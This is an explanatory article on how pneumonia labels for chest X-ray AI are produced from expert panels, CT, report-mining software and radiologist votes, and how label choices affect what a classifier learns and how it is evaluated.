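A model trained on radiologists' readings can learn their systematic errors, and a test that uses similar readings as its reference will count those errors as correct. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*. They trained a neural network on frontal X-rays from three public collections, including CheXpert, that together held 700,555 images. The yes-or-no pneumonia labels came from radiologists' routine interpretations. Hofmeister and colleagues count 62,298 pneumonia cases in CheXpert, about three times the number of positive and uncertain pneumonia labels that Irvin and colleagues reported, so the label they used was probably broader. On images held back from the same collections,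 the network had an AUC of 0.985.

They then tested it on 430 patients with suspected pneumonia. Of these, 200 were patients over 65 at Geneva University Hospitals, with a median age of 84, and 230 were PACSCAN patients whose X-rays the researchers could retrieve. The network's AUC was 0.74 in both groups.

The reference in each group was the diagnosis of an expert panel, which used CT along with everything else known about the patient. *Accuracy of C-reactive protein, procalcitonin, serum amyloid A and neopterin* (Prendki, Malézieux-Picard and colleagues, 2020) describes the Geneva procedure. Senior physicians, including chest radiologists, had each patient's X-rays, CT scan, clinical notes, blood tests and microbiology results, and knew how the illness had turned out. They rated the probability of pneumonia as low, intermediate or high. When their ratings differed, they reviewed the case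 using the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to revise their judgements until they reach consensus. Even with all this information, the panel's final rating was intermediate for 34 patients, about one in six, while 99 were rated high and 67 low. The researchers counted both high and intermediate as pneumonia. For PACSCAN, Hofmeister and colleagues counted "definite" and "probable" as pneumonia, and "possible" and "excluded" as no pneumonia.

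| Who read what | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, 200 patients** | | | | |
| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 0.58 | 77% | 39% | 64.0% |
| Radiologist 1, X-ray | 0.78 | 70% | 87% | 75.5% |
| Radiologist 2, X-ray | 0.73 | 68% | 78% | 71.0% |
| Network, X-ray | 0.74 | 74% | 64% | 71.0% |
| Radiologist, low-dose CT | 0.82 | 73% | 91% | 79.0% |
| **PACSCAN, 230 patients** | | | | |
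| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 0.64 | 61% | 66% | 63.0% |
| Radiologist, X-ray | 0.72 | 68% | 76% | 70.9% |
| Network, X-ray | 0.74 | 72% | 73% | 72.6% |
| Radiologist, CT | 0.92 | 87% | 93% | 89.6% |

The network's AUC was not significantly different from any radiologist's, and it was significantly higher than the emergency physicians', even though the physicians had the patients' clinical information. However, the Geneva comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because the study included only patients whose doctors already had a working diagnosis of pneumonia that warranted antibiotics. Calling every Geneva patient positive would have been right 66.5% of the time, slightly more often than the physicians were.

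CT was clearly better than X-ray in PACSCAN. In Geneva, CT's sensitivity was no higher than the network's, and its advantage was fewer false alarms. The panels had seen the CT scans, which probably favoured CT in both comparisons.

Hofmeister and colleagues contrast their AUC of 0.74 with the 0.99 from a 2020 meta-analysis of models tested against radiologists' diagnoses, and conclude that earlier work overestimated such models. The different reference plausibly explains much of the gap, but the patients differed too. About 60% of the X-rays came from bedridden patients, whose images are harder to read. All the patients had suspected pneumonia, and half of those in Geneva had chronic heart failure, which can mimic it. To isolate the effect of the reference, researchers would have to score the same network on the same images against both radiologists' X-ray readings and the panel. Senior radiologists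 scored about the same as the network on these patients, which suggests that the X-rays themselves limited the result.

Test sets can also leave out difficult cases. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* used a set of 50 X-rays whose labels were checked unusually thoroughly. A positive image needed a radiologist's positive reading, antibiotic treatment, and improvement on both later imaging and examination. A negative one needed a negative reading, a clear CT within a day and no antibiotics. These labels are probably very reliable, but neither definition could include a pneumonia that the radiologist missed on X-ray, so a high score on this set would not measure performance on such cases.

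### Limits of CT as a reference

*Concordance of chest x-ray with chest CT by body mass index* gives the radiation dose as about 6.1 millisieverts for a chest CT and 0.1 for an X-ray, so doctors usually need a reason to order a CT. An unclear X-ray is one such reason, so difficult images are overrepresented in the comparison. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a test of X-ray software at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, included only patients whose doctors had ordered a CT. The researchers caution that such a group may contain more abnormalities than ordinary emergency or screening patients do. Studies that scan everyone with suspected pneumonia avoid much of this problem, but they provide little evidence about people whom nobody suspected of having it. In Geneva, only 200 of the 899 patients screened took part.

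An opacity can also change between the X-ray and the CT, especially if fluid or a partly collapsed area of lung caused it. Hofmeister and colleagues report an interval of up to 12 hours in Geneva, and the PACSCAN doctors scanned patients within four hours of enrolment. Some mismatches that look like reading errors may therefore be real changes in the lung.

CT labels also depend on human readers, who can disagree. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten emergency clinicians took a short course and then read 128 scans. They agreed with an experienced radiologist on 78% of readings, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Because they were not radiologists, this probably overstates the disagreement among specialists.

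Most importantly, CT shows opacities rather than infections. Lorentzen compared both kinds of image with an expert diagnosis and found a kappa of 0.31 for X-ray and 0.37 for standard CT, a statistically significant but small improvement. In *The yield of chest X-ray or ultra-low-dose chest-CT* (2023), van den Berk, Lejeune and colleagues studied people with a suspected lung infection but no respiratory symptoms. Of the 24 whose ultra-low-dose CT showed pneumonia, 11 did not have that diagnosis on day 28.

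The same pattern appeared in OPTIMACT, a larger Dutch trial that randomly assigned 2,418 emergency patients to ultra-low-dose CT or X-ray. *Diagnostic accuracy of ultra-low-dose chest CT vs chest X-ray* (Kanglie, van den Berk and colleagues, 2025) compared the imaging diagnoses with the diagnosis on day 28. The CT group had 1.5 times as many correct pneumonia diagnoses as the X-ray group, but also 1.75 times as many false ones. Radiologists were certain of 37% of their pneumonia diagnoses on CT and 23% on X-ray. Their pneumonia diagnoses were correct about as often with either method.

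The additional diagnoses did not clearly help patients. Van den Berk, Kanglie and colleagues, in *Ultra-low-dose CT versus chest X-ray for patients suspected of pulmonary disease*, found comparable short-term functional health in the two OPTIMACT groups. Among 492 patients with suspected pneumonia, *Limited Clinical Impact of Ultralow-Dose Computed Tomography in Suspected Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2023) likewise reports no evidence that CT changed antibiotic treatment or outcomes. These results are group averages, so they do not rule out a benefit for the few patients whose pneumonia only CT would reveal, but they make it harder to judge how serious an error it is when an X-ray label misses those pneumonias.

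## Dataset records and panel experiments: how several readings become one label

The builders of large X-ray datasets rarely have a CT scan or an expert panel's diagnosis for each patient, so they need rules for how many people read each image, how to count a doubtful answer and who settles a disagreement. The builders of three widely used datasets have described their rules in enough detail to show how a borderline image would be labeled.

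### The RSNA pneumonia dataset

For the RSNA's 2018 competition, Shih and colleagues started from about 112,000 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released with labels that software had extracted from reports. They chose 30,000 frontal views. Half had a label of "pneumonia", "infiltration" or "consolidation", a quarter had "no findings", and a quarter had neither. Because the labels were not always accurate, they had radiologists read the images again.

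Eighteen radiologists from 16 institutions took part. Six represented the RSNA, and the other 12 were chest specialists from the Society of Thoracic Radiology. All 18 first practised on the same 50 X-rays without seeing one another's answers, and then compared their answers. On one practice image, two readers saw nothing suspicious, while the others marked opacities but disagreed on whether the probability of pneumonia was medium or high.

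In the main task, a reader who saw a suspicious opacity drew a box around it and rated the probability of pneumonia as high, medium or low. A reader who saw no such opacity chose either "Normal" or "No Opacity/Not Normal", which included images with other abnormalities, such as an obvious mass. A reader who could not decide could flag the image, and a chest radiologist with 11 years of experience then picked a category.

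The six RSNA readers divided the 30,000 images at random, 5,000 each, and the team dropped 106 that showed the wrong body part, a side view or too little of the chest. Pairs of chest specialists then reread 4,527 of the images, mainly to supply the competition's test set. Another 707 images had received only one specialist reading when time ran out, and Shih and colleagues replaced the RSNA reader's answer with the specialist's for those.

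Most of the 4,527 images with three readings had some form of majority. At least two readers chose "Normal" for 1,455 images and "No Opacity/Not Normal" for 1,200, and the readers' boxes overlapped on 1,214. No image belongs to more than one of these groups, so 658 images, about one in seven, belong to none. On those, the three readers either chose three different categories or suspected pneumonia in different parts of the lungs.

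One of two senior chest radiologists adjudicated any image that had no majority category or had an isolated box, meaning a box that overlapped neither of the other readers' boxes. They adjudicated 1,380 images in total, or 30%. That figure should include all 658 images above, so about 720 others had a majority category but also an isolated box.

The adjudicator saw all three readings and decided alone. An isolated box that the adjudicator accepted stayed in the dataset as a "positive minority opinion", so an image could be labeled positive even if two of its three readers had seen nothing suspicious. The final label is therefore a majority vote only when no reader drew an isolated box.

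Finally, Shih and colleagues deleted every low-probability box and merged the medium and high ratings into "likely pneumonia". If a low-probability box was the only one on an image, the image became "No Opacity/Not Normal". The table shows how four imaginary images would be labeled, with "negative" meaning "No Opacity/Not Normal".

| Three readings of one image | Label if the image has only one of these readings | Label if it has all three |
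|---|---|---|
| High, high, high | Likely pneumonia | Likely pneumonia |
| Medium, medium, no suspicious opacity | Likely pneumonia from two of the readers, negative from the third | Likely pneumonia, if the two boxes overlap |
| Medium, no suspicious opacity, no suspicious opacity | Likely pneumonia from one of the readers, negative from the other two | The adjudicator decides |
| Low, low, low | Negative | Negative |

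In the bottom row, all three radiologists thought pneumonia was possible, but the image gets the same label as one showing an obvious mass in otherwise clear lungs. If one of them had answered "medium" or "high", that answer alone would have made the image positive in the single-reading part of the dataset. For the two middle rows, the training label depends on which of the six RSNA readers received the image.

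The test set consists of 3,000 images with three readings each. The remaining 1,527 images with three readings went into the training set, so about 94% of the roughly 26,900 training images were read by only one person. Most training labels came from the six RSNA readers, whereas chest specialists supplied two of the three readings for every test image and settled the disputes. Some of a model's errors on this test therefore arise only because the training and test labels were made under different rules.

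When readers' boxes overlapped enough, Shih and colleagues kept only the shared area, which made the test boxes smaller. The test boxes averaged 51,063 pixels, compared with 77,663 in the training set. A model that perfectly learned the typical size of the training boxes would draw boxes about 50% larger in area than the test boxes.

Shih and colleagues list the small number of triple readings as a limitation and attribute it to volunteers' limited time. They also released the unadjudicated version, which keeps the probability ratings and, for about 4,500 images, the separate answers of three radiologists. Researchers can use it to apply rules other than those above.

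The RSNA's newer collection, REVEAL-CXR, treats doubtful findings in almost the opposite way. Wei and colleagues told readers to choose "agree mostly" if a suggested label was plausible, even when the finding was subtle or equivocal. A faint opacity that the software had picked up from the report would therefore tend to stay in the labels, whereas in 2018 a faint opacity was dropped if its reader rated it as low probability.

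### CheXpert and VinDr-CXR

CheXpert's training labels come from reports, but Irvin and colleagues had radiologists read the images for two smaller sets. Three radiologists read the 200 validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, and eight read the 500 test images. The three who had read the validation set and two others chosen at random voted on the test labels. Irvin and colleagues compared the remaining three with the model.

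Each reader could answer "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" or "absent". Irvin and colleagues turned the first two answers into "yes" and the last two into "no" before counting the votes. As a result, an image labeled negative can have looked more suspicious to the readers, on average, than one labeled positive. Suppose two readers answer "present" for one image and three answer "uncertain unlikely". The vote is 2–3, so the label is negative. For another image, three readers answer "uncertain likely" and two answer "absent", so the vote is 3–2 and the label is positive. If the four answers are worth 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, the first image averages 0.60 and the second 0.40.

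The five voters disagreed about atelectasis on 268 of the 500 images in this test set, according to counts in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). All five reported it on 32 images, and all five ruled it out on the other 200. The released label does not distinguish a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one.

The test patients also have a second set of labels, described in *VisualCheXbert* (2021), which a radiologist assigned from the written reports without seeing the X-rays. A developer can therefore score a model against either the readers' vote or the report labels, and has to say which.

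*VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes how 17 radiologists, each with at least eight years of experience, labelled 18,000 X-rays from two large hospitals in Hanoi without any clinical information. They could mark 22 kinds of finding, including consolidation, infiltration and lung opacity, and choose from six overall labels, including pneumonia. The dataset therefore records pneumonia as a reader's overall impression, separately from the visible opacity.

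Three radiologists independently read each of the 15,000 training images. Nguyen and colleagues describe the labels on the 3,000 test images as the consensus of five radiologists. Three radiologists first read each test image independently, then two more experienced radiologists reviewed those readings, discussed them with each other and chose the final label without a vote among the five.

| Set | Images | Readers per image | How the label is decided |
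|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA 2018, training | About 26,900 | 1 for most images | That reader's answer, with low-probability opacities counted as negative |
| RSNA 2018, test | 3,000 | 3 | Majority vote, with one adjudicator for disputed images |
| CheXpert, validation | 200 | 3 | Majority vote |
| CheXpert, test | 500 | 8, of whom 5 vote | Majority vote |
| VinDr-CXR, training | 15,000 | 3 | Left to the user, who receives all three readings |
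| VinDr-CXR, test | 3,000 | 3, then 2 reviewers | The reviewers, after discussion |

For the VinDr-CXR training images, Nguyen and colleagues released every reading with a code for the reader, so users can calculate vote shares or compare individual radiologists. For the test images they released only the final label, so researchers who train a model to predict vote shares can't check its predictions against real vote shares on those images.

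The two VinDr-CXR procedures may also have produced different rates of pneumonia labels. By majority vote, 469 of the training images (3.1%) show pneumonia, compared with 246 of the test images (8.2%). Nguyen and colleagues chose the images at random, and the share with no finding was similar (71% in training, 68% in test). Consolidation was about four times as common in the test set, while the vaguer "lung opacity" was slightly less common.

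Majority voting could produce this pattern. If three readers all see something abnormal but one calls it pneumonia, one tuberculosis and one "other disease", no label gets two votes. Two reviewers who discuss the same image will probably agree on a label. The patients may also have differed, since the median recorded age was 44 in the training set and 32 in the test set. The published counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a model that learns how often pneumonia occurs in the training labels will tend to output probabilities that are too low for the test labels.

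### Would another panel give the same label?

Suppose that 60% of all qualified radiologists would call pneumonia on a particular X-ray, and that a dataset builder picks five of them at random. The panel's label is negative if no more than two of the five say yes:

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 32%

The panel therefore votes no 32% of the time and yes 68% of the time. If a second builder picks five other radiologists, the two panels disagree 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 43% of the time. None of the readers in this example has made a mistake. They are divided about the image, and the majority depends on which readers are picked.

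| Share of radiologists who would say yes | Two single readers conflict | Two panels of three conflict | Two panels of five conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 32% | 19% | 11% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 43% |

Voting almost eliminates conflict on the easy image in the top row, where the occasional "no" is probably a slip. On the divided image, going from one reader to five reduces conflict by only five percentage points, and each panel would need more than 60 readers to reduce conflict to about 10%. Giving better readers more weight wouldn't help, because the readers in the example are equally good.

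Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, formed new panels from the answers of all eight CheXpert test readers and compared the panels' majority labels. There are 56 ways to choose five readers from eight. If three of the eight say yes to an image, 10 of the 56 panels label it positive. If four say yes, half do. The choice of panel makes no difference only when at most two or at least six of the eight say yes.

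Abdalla and Fine found that the labels for pneumonia and consolidation depended heavily on which readers were on the panel. The RSNA's catalogue entry for the data, *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations*, gives agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but describes it as low for pneumonia and consolidation. Panels with no members in common would probably disagree more often than these did, because any two panels of five drawn from the same eight people share at least two members, and about three on average.

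Abdalla and Fine had the readers' yes-or-no answers but not their four-step answers, and they did not examine the images. Their results therefore can't show whether readers disagreed because an image was unclear or because they understood "pneumonia" differently. They recommend that dataset builders publish measures of reader disagreement alongside their labels, and that developers consider soft labels where appropriate.

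Removing one voter can also change a label. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) scores each of CheXpert's five voters against a label rebuilt from the other four votes, which is positive only if at least three of them are yes. Suppose an image has three yes votes and two no votes. For each reader who voted yes, only two of the other four votes are yes, so the rebuilt label is negative. For each reader who voted no, three of the other four are yes, so the rebuilt label is positive. All five readers therefore count as wrong on the same image. The study covers five findings and not pneumonia, but the same arithmetic applies to any vote of three yes to two no.

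Voting is still useful. Irvin and colleagues' model beat each of the three radiologists individually on three findings, but it did not beat their majority vote on any of them. For these findings, one panel's vote was evidently closer to another panel's vote than a single reader's answer was.

### Voting compared with discussion

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared two separate panels, which re-forming panels from the same eight people cannot do. The team, most of whom worked at Google, collected 1,100 frontal X-rays from five Indian hospitals and deliberately included many abnormal ones. Nine American radiologists formed two groups, one of four and one of five. Three members of each group read each image, so every image had six readings.

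The readers looked for six findings, which did not include pneumonia; the closest was airspace opacity. After reading alone, the three readers in each group discussed their disagreements online. In each round, they relabelled the image and left anonymous comments for the other two. The anonymity was meant to stop a senior or forceful colleague from dominating. The first group could continue for up to five rounds and the second for two, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements.

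Duggan and colleagues measured agreement between the two groups with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works well when different people read different images. They compared four ways of producing a label: one random reader from each group, each group's majority vote, a positive label if any of the three readers said yes, and the result after discussion.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority of three | Any of three says yes | After discussion |
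|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule (a small round opacity) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting made the two groups agree more on every finding. Discussion increased agreement a good deal further for fractures and edema but not for airspace opacity, probably because of what the readers were disagreeing about. With fractures, one reader had usually spotted something the others had missed, and they accepted it once they knew where to look. That is also why the any-of-three rule worked best for fractures.

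With airspace opacity, the readers mostly saw the same white area but disagreed about whether it was consolidation, a partly collapsed lung or edema. In the first group, readers initially disagreed between airspace opacity and edema on 51 images. After discussion, they labeled 20 as opacity alone, 11 as edema alone, 15 as both and 5 as neither. Another group of readers starting from the same uncertainty could easily have chosen different labels.

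Duggan and colleagues found that 88% of disagreements within groups were resolved within two rounds of discussion. But agreement between the groups on airspace opacity was no higher after the discussions than before. Unanimity within one group therefore did not reliably predict another group's answer, and a dataset builder who saw only one group could overestimate the reliability of its labels. For one image with a possible pneumothorax, the groups settled on opposite answers after discussion.

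Discussion also changed how many images were labeled positive. In the first group, the number of positives rose by 8% to 66% for every finding except edema, where it fell by 6%. After discussion, the second group still reported more airspace opacities than the first. Two teams using the same images and procedure, but different groups of readers, would therefore have released datasets with different rates of airspace opacity.

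Duggan and colleagues think a majority vote may be enough for disputes over the type of opacity, but that settling them may require another kind of imaging. They recommend written thresholds for edema and an enlarged heart, where readers differ about how much is too much. Their readers were fully qualified but had no extra training in chest imaging, and none had the patient's history. Because the study had no CT scans, it can show which procedure gives more repeatable labels but not which gives more accurate ones.

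### Audits of released labels

Another way to check a dataset is to have new radiologists read images whose labels are already public. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020), three radiologists read 1,344 X-rays from the NIH collection for signs of any abnormality. Their majority vote matched the labels that software had extracted from the reports on 97% of images. The match rose to 98% after a person corrected the software's labels against the reports. The readers also agreed well with one another (average kappa 0.90). Agreement varies greatly with the question, and deciding whether an X-ray is abnormal is much easier than deciding whether the abnormality is pneumonia.

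According to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined the NIH labels and those of a second public collection, and concluded that the errors in each followed from the weaknesses of its labelling method. He suggested that dataset builders also make a smaller set only for testing, labelled with a better method and preferably by experts looking at the images. CheXpert has a test set of this kind.

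*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, September 2025) audits CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital. Both collections use the CheXpert software to extract labels from reports. Two experienced radiologists reviewed 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels, and said whether they agreed with the label, proposing another if they didn't.

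| Label checked | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All 120 images | 52% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

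Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection. For pneumonia in CheXpert, one agreed with 7 of the 20 labels and the other with 3. When they rejected a pneumonia label, they usually replaced it with "no finding", pleural effusion or atelectasis.

To find out whether the radiologists or the labels were wrong, Rafferty and Rajan checked the reports for every image on which at least one radiologist had disagreed with the label. The report supported the radiologist on 61 of 71 such images in MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 in CheXpert, so most of these errors arose after the original radiologist wrote the report. In one example, the software labelled the image as pneumonia even though the report's closing summary said there was no definite consolidation to suggest pneumonia.

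Such errors are likely because the software counts a mention as positive unless a rule marks it as uncertain or negative, and the rules can easily miss a "no" several words before "pneumonia". Irvin and colleagues tested the software on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. For pneumonia, its F1 score was 0.99 for spotting a mention but 0.75 for recognising a negative one, compared with 0.98 for negative mentions of consolidation. The method behind the NIH labels scored 0.66 for spotting a mention of pneumonia, 0.70 for recognising a negative one and 0.25 for recognising an uncertain one.

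The audit used only 20 images per label, and its overall percentages are not error rates for the collections, because Rafferty and Rajan gave rare and common labels equal weight. CheXpert has far more effusions than pneumonias, so a random sample would probably have matched better. The audit also provides little information about missed pneumonias, since only 20 images in each collection were labeled as having no finding. Some of the published counts are inconsistent. For example, the breakdown of the 71 MIMIC-CXR reports adds up to 74.

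The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on 24 of the MIMIC-CXR images and 23 of the CheXpert images, about a fifth of each sample, with one accepting the label and the other rejecting it. In 40 of these 47 cases, the one who rejected the label saw no abnormality or could not make out the one the label named. These disagreements were most common for pneumonia, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Better labeling software would correct the label when the report plainly rules out pneumonia, but it would not resolve cases where one radiologist sees an opacity and the other sees a normal lung.

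## Theory: what a classifier learns from one reading, a majority vote and a vote share

A dataset builder with several readings of an image can release one reading, the majority label, or the share of readers who reported pneumonia. This choice slightly changes what a classifier learns to predict.

### The target behind each kind of label

For a given image, let *q* be the probability that a reader picked at random from a large pool of qualified readers would call pneumonia. Nobody observes *q* directly. The dataset builder picks *n* readers, *k* of them call pneumonia, and the vote share is *s* = *k*/*n*. Over all possible picks of readers, the average of *s* is *q*.

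To train on vote shares, a developer puts *s* in place of the yes-or-no label in the cross-entropy loss. If the classifier outputs *p*,

loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

Because *s* appears only as a multiplier, averaging over the possible picks of readers just replaces it with *q*:

average loss = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

The slope of this average loss as *p* changes is

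slope = (*p* − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

The slope is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the output towards the probability that a reader would say yes. If *q* is 0.6, the average loss is 0.67 at an output of 0.6 and 0.98 at an output of 0.9.

A classifier trained on one randomly chosen reading per image also learns *q*. The reading is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so it averages *q*, and the rest of the derivation doesn't change. But single readings are noisier. On the 60% image, a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) = 0.22 for a five-reader vote share, so a classifier trained on single readings needs more images to average out the noise. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that entering each reader's answer as a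 separate training example amounts to using the vote share.

Majority voting changes the classifier's target. In the earlier example of two panels, a majority of five readers calls the 60% image positive 68% of the time, so the classifier's output moves towards 0.68 instead of 0.6. For an image that 20% of readers would call positive, the output moves towards 0.06.

| Share of readers who would say yes | Target with one reading or a vote share | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of 25 |
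|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | above 0.999 |

Every column puts the images in the same order and on the same side of 0.5. Training on majority labels is therefore enough, in principle, for a developer who cares only about ranking images or predicting the answer most readers would give. But the outputs are too extreme as estimates of the share of readers who would report pneumonia, and adding readers makes them more extreme. A developer who knew that exactly five people had voted on every image could convert 0.06 back to 0.20. That isn't possible with rules like the RSNA's, because the number of readers varied and an adjudicator could keep a minority opinion.

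The derivation gives the output that training pushes a classifier towards, but real classifiers may not reach it. A classifier that can't tell two images apart will output the average of their *q* values for both. A large network can also memorise its training labels. If those labels are single readings, its outputs on the training images will be close to 0 or 1. If they are vote shares, its output for an image with a 3–2 vote for pneumonia will be close to 0.6.

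### More images or more readers

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out how quickly a simple classifier improves with each kind of label. In their model, the classifier gives each image a score, and every reader's chance of saying yes rises with the same score. They measured how much the classifier's dividing line between yes and no would vary if someone repeated the whole exercise with new images and readings. For *N* images with *n* readers each, the variance shrinks in proportion to

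1 / (*N* × *n*) when training on every reading, and 1 / (*N* × √*n*) when training on majority votes

Majority voting wastes information because a label helps to locate the dividing line only if it could have been either positive or negative. With many readers, the majority label is nearly certain unless *q* is very close to one half, and only about one image in √*n* is that close.

With a fixed budget of *R* readings, *N* = *R*/*n*. Training on every reading gives a variance proportional to 1/*R*, however the builder spreads the readings over images. Training on majority votes gives a variance proportional to √*n*/*R*, so increasing the panel from 25 to 100 readers roughly doubles it.

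This assumes that the developer has the right formula for how a reader's chance of saying yes rises with the score. If the formula is wrong, or if readers differ in ways it ignores, the variance from training on every reading takes the form

(*a* + *b*/*n*) / *N*

where *b* comes from the randomness of individual readings and *a* from the wrong formula. Extra readers shrink only *b*. Majority voting keeps improving as the panel grows, so on a fixed set of images with many readers each it can overtake the fuller data. But with a fixed budget the expression becomes (*an* + *b*)/*R*, which is smallest when *n* is 1. As a guide to training, then, the theory favours spreading readings over more images.

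Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, use a different model, in which each image has a hidden true label and readers get it wrong at a fixed rate. They conclude that separate labels are preferable when readers err often or are few. If three readers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are each wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35% of the time, so majority voting discards two-thirds of the labels for little gain in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues found almost the opposite, that the disadvantage of majority voting shrinks as the problem gets noisier. In their model, "noisier" means that more images sit near an even split, whereas Wei, Zhu and colleagues treat all images of the same class as equally borderline. They also compare worst-case bounds on the error, which may not rank the methods as the actual errors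 would.

Both models assume that images cost nothing. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples several times, if the labellers are good enough. It cites earlier work in which the better choice also depended on the price of a new example and on how flexible the classifier was. Hospital archives hold far more X-rays than radiologists have time to read, which favours single readings for training. For a rare disease or at a small hospital, the supply of images may run out before the radiologists' time does.

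A dataset builder can also decide image by image whether to relabel an old example or label a new one. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates at each step which would be more informative. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that sending doubtful examples back to the same annotator can bring benefits similar to those of hiring several. On chest X-rays this would catch some slips, since the Kilifi readers often contradicted their own earlier answers, but it would not change a reader's usual threshold for a positive label.

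### When each reader labels a separate batch

The case for using one reading per image depends on assigning images to readers at random. Suppose radiologist A, who worries about missing infections, would call a faint haze pneumonia 80% of the time, and radiologist B would do so 20% of the time. If each image goes to a randomly chosen radiologist, the classifier trains on both radiologists' labels for every kind of image, and its output for the haze moves towards 0.5.

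Suppose instead that A labels everything from one hospital and B everything from another. X-rays from two hospitals usually differ in contrast, in the markers on the film or in how patients lie, and a neural network can pick up such differences. The output then moves towards

(probability that A labelled an image like this) × 0.8 + (probability that B did) × 0.2

If the network can identify the hospital perfectly, it outputs 0.8 for the haze at A's hospital and 0.2 at the other. If it assigns only a 75% probability to an image coming from A's hospital, it outputs 0.65. More training images make this worse, because the network gets better at recognising the hospital. A test set labelled in the same way won't expose the problem, because it pairs the same reading habits with the same hospitals.

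Shih and colleagues divided the images in the RSNA dataset among six readers at random, so that no reader's habits would be systematically linked to one kind of image. Labels derived from reports lack this protection. A radiologist who covers intensive care will mostly report bedside X-rays of very sick patients, so that person's phrasing will mostly occur with images of that kind. Dataset builders who can't randomise can at least measure how far readers' habits differ by having all of them label a shared subset.

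### Estimating each reader's errors without the right answer

Vote shares and majority votes count every reader equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each observer's error rate when the true answers are unknown. They were concerned with errors in patient records, and the method has since become a standard tool for combining labels from many online workers.

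The method assumes that every image has a true label that nobody sees. The unknowns are the prevalence π, which is the share of images that are truly positive, and an error table for each reader. These are the tables for two imaginary readers:

| True label | A says yes | A says no | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

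Reader A has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9. Reader B has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, and so misses more cases but raises fewer false alarms. The method also assumes that each reader's table is the same for every image and that, once the true label is fixed, one reader's mistake says nothing about another's. For yes-or-no labels it runs as follows:

1. Give each image a provisional probability μ of being truly positive. The vote share will do as a start.
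2. Treat these probabilities as correct and fill in the tables. The prevalence is the average μ. A reader's sensitivity is the total μ of the images they called positive, divided by the total μ of all the images they read. Specificity uses 1 − μ and the negative calls in the same way.
3. Use the new tables to recalculate μ for each image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If *a* is the probability of the readers' answers when the image is truly positive, and *b* their probability when it is truly negative, then

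μ = π*a* / [π*a* + (1 − π)*b*]

Suppose that 20% of images show pneumonia, A says yes and B says no. Then *a* = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and *b* = 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so

μ = (0.2 × 0.36) / (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.095) = 0.072 / 0.148 = 0.49

If A says no and B says yes, μ is only 0.25, although the vote share is one half in both cases. A's "no" is strong evidence against pneumonia because A rarely misses it. μ also depends on prevalence. If only 5% of images were positive, μ would be 0.17 for the first split.

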